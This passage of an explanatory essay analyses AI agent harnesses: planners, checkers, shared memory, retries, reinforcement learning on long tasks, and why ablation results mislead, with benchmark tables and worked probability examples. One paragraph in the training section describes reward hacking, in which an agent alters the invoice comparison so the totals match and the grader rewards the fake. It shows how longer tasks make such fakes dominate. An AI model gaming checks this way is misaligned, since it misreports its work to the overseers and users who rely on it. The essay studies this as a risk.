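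*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested the same idea on 274 tasks with ten models and seven harnesses. When a score of at least 0.8 counted as success, stronger models depended less on the harness, with a correlation of −0.73. When only a perfect score counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Better models may need less help from the harness to do most of a job but still depend on it to finish.

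StructAgent's results do not show a steady decline either. On short desktop tasks, it helped the middle one of three models most:

| Model | Alone | With StructAgent | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% | 15% |

A plan and a checker's comments may not help a model much unless it is good enough to use them. Results from three models with one run per task can't establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that the weakest model gains most from such help.

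Software that adds little on short tasks can also help more on longer ones. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a harness that works directly on files and stored data instead of screenshots. This raised the success rate only from 77.3% to 78.4% on the short tasks in the older OSWorld test, but from 20.6% to 26.9% on the much longer tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its harness for building applications. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent worked in sprints, building one feature at a time, and a separate evaluator tested each feature. Opus 4.6 could work without sprints, and the evaluator tested only once, at the end. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks that the new model handled reliably, but it still found problems in the parts that were hardest for the model. Anthropic also kept the planner, because without it the agent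 built a simpler application than the planner would have specified.

This is one engineer's judgement, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests how both sides could be right. Better models may make each piece of supporting software unnecessary for a particular task, while people who give every new model harder tasks keep needing some of it.

### Training a model on long tasks

Developers can try to train a model to work without a checker or planner built around it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the results, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Training can't provide the persistence Osmani describes, because the log has to survive a crash, but it could teach habits such as checking a total before reporting success.

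The difficulty is that a long task gives one late signal for thousands of steps. In a simple version of the method, the adjustment to every action in an attempt is proportional to

R − b

Here R is the reward for the whole attempt, say 1 for success and 0 for failure, and b is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts the billing migration 16 times, with a 1% chance of success each time. There is an 85% chance that all 16 fail. If they do, R and b are both 0, so training doesn't change the model, even though the attempts may have taken days.

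If one attempt succeeds, every action in it gets the same positive adjustment of 0.94, so the comparison that exposed the missing discount is rewarded no more than a pointless search through an empty folder. Thousands of successful attempts would average out much of this noise, but successes on long tasks are rare and expensive.

Chen and colleagues find that researchers respond by rewarding individual steps or working out which steps deserve credit for the result. The billing agent could earn points for converting the customer table and comparing the invoices. More frequent rewards make learning easier, but developers have to decide in advance what counts as progress, and the agent can collect points for steps that don't lead to correct invoices.

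An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing the work. Suppose it completes the migration honestly in 5% of attempts, and in another 15% it alters the comparison so that the totals match. If the grader can't tell the difference, three quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are fakes. Longer tasks make this worse. If the agent had a constant failure rate, doubling the length of the task would cut its honest success rate from 5% to 0.25%, while altering the comparison would be as easy as before. More than 98% of the rewarded attempts would be fakes.

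Training therefore doesn't remove the need for a good checker, because somebody has to build one before the model can learn from it.

Models may also learn habits that suit a particular harness. In Koc and colleagues' tests, the three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, than their average, and all three scored worst there. But none of them did much better in OpenAI's Codex than in the other harnesses, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing from Claude Code. The fit between model and harness matters, but it doesn't depend only on whether the same company made both.

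### Why the parts don't add up

Researchers often measure the value of a mechanism with an ablation, which means removing it and seeing how much worse the system does. Yang and colleagues did this for three parts of StateAct on the 108 tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*:

| Version of StateAct | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29 | 61.6% |
| Without the final checker | 25 | 57.5% |
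| Without compaction and the saved plan | 23 | 58.7% |
| Main agent works through the screen | 20 | 51.3% |

The losses from removing parts of StateAct add up to 19 tasks, but the complete system finished only about seven more than an ordinary screenshot-based harness, so the checker can't be credited with four of those seven. Without direct access to files, StateAct did worse than the ordinary harness, presumably because its other parts rely on that access. The ranking of the parts also depends on the measure, since removing the checker loses fewer completed tasks than removing compaction and the plan, but more partial credit. The differences are small enough that chance could also change the ranking.

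Retries and checkers show why losses can add up to more than the total gain. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of independent attempts and may try three times. A checker approves every correct result but also some wrong ones, and the agent delivers the first result that passes. The chance of delivering a correct result is

0.4 × (1 + q + q²), where q = 0.6 × (share of wrong results that the checker rejects)

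| Share of wrong results rejected | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 43% |

A perfect checker and two retries together raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 78%. Either one alone leaves it at 40%, because without retries the checker can only reject failures, and without a checker the agent delivers its first attempt. Removing either one therefore lowers success by 38 points, and adding the two losses would give 76 points, twice the actual gain.

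StateAct's checker is closer to the last row. It finally approved 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it, not counting faults the agent had already repaired after an earlier rejection. It could catch a calendar with only 8 of 14 events saved, but it usually missed wrong values because it read the same sources as the agent and interpreted them the same way. The agent had to retry 28 tasks and fully completed six of them.

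Wu and colleagues found the same dependence when a judge picked the best of five attempts. The extra attempts helped only when the judge saw reliable evidence, such as the contents of the spreadsheet cells. Without it, the judge's choices were close to random or even harmful.

Other mechanisms can replace each other. Suppose an automatic comparison and an accountant would each catch the missing discount. Removing either one alone does no harm, so separate ablations would make both look useless, even though removing both would send 900 customers the wrong invoice.

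The effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. *Agentic Robot* (2025), a study of robot arms, reports that removing the recovery routine lowered success by 2.1 percentage points, while replacing the trained checker with an untrained one lowered it by 26.5. The untrained checker often failed to recognise finished steps, so the robot kept repeating them. The 26.5-point drop therefore measures the damage from a bad checker, not the loss from having none, and it can't show that checking matters twelve times as much as recovery.

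A bad memory can do similar harm. StructAgent's Minecraft version could draw on records of past successes and a store of recipes. The records included stone tools but no iron ones, so when the agent checked them first, it kept retrieving plans for stone tools when the task called for iron, and it failed all 17 tasks. When it used both sources together, it succeeded on 11.

Sharing such a memory among agents would spread the problem. If one agent in the billing project wrongly records that no customer has a special price, every other agent can make the same mistake in its own batch. A correct record would help all of them, so shared memory is much more useful when something checks what goes into it, as StructAgent's verifier does for its shared record.

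A better experiment would test repair, memory, checking and division of labour in every combination, which makes 16 if each is either on or off. At StateAct's cost of about $7.80 per task, running all 108 tasks once in each combination would cost roughly $13,500 for one model. It would take many repetitions to tell a four-task difference from chance, and the results could change with the next model or with longer tasks. The experiment still couldn't test judgement, because judgement isn't a part of the harness that anyone can switch off.
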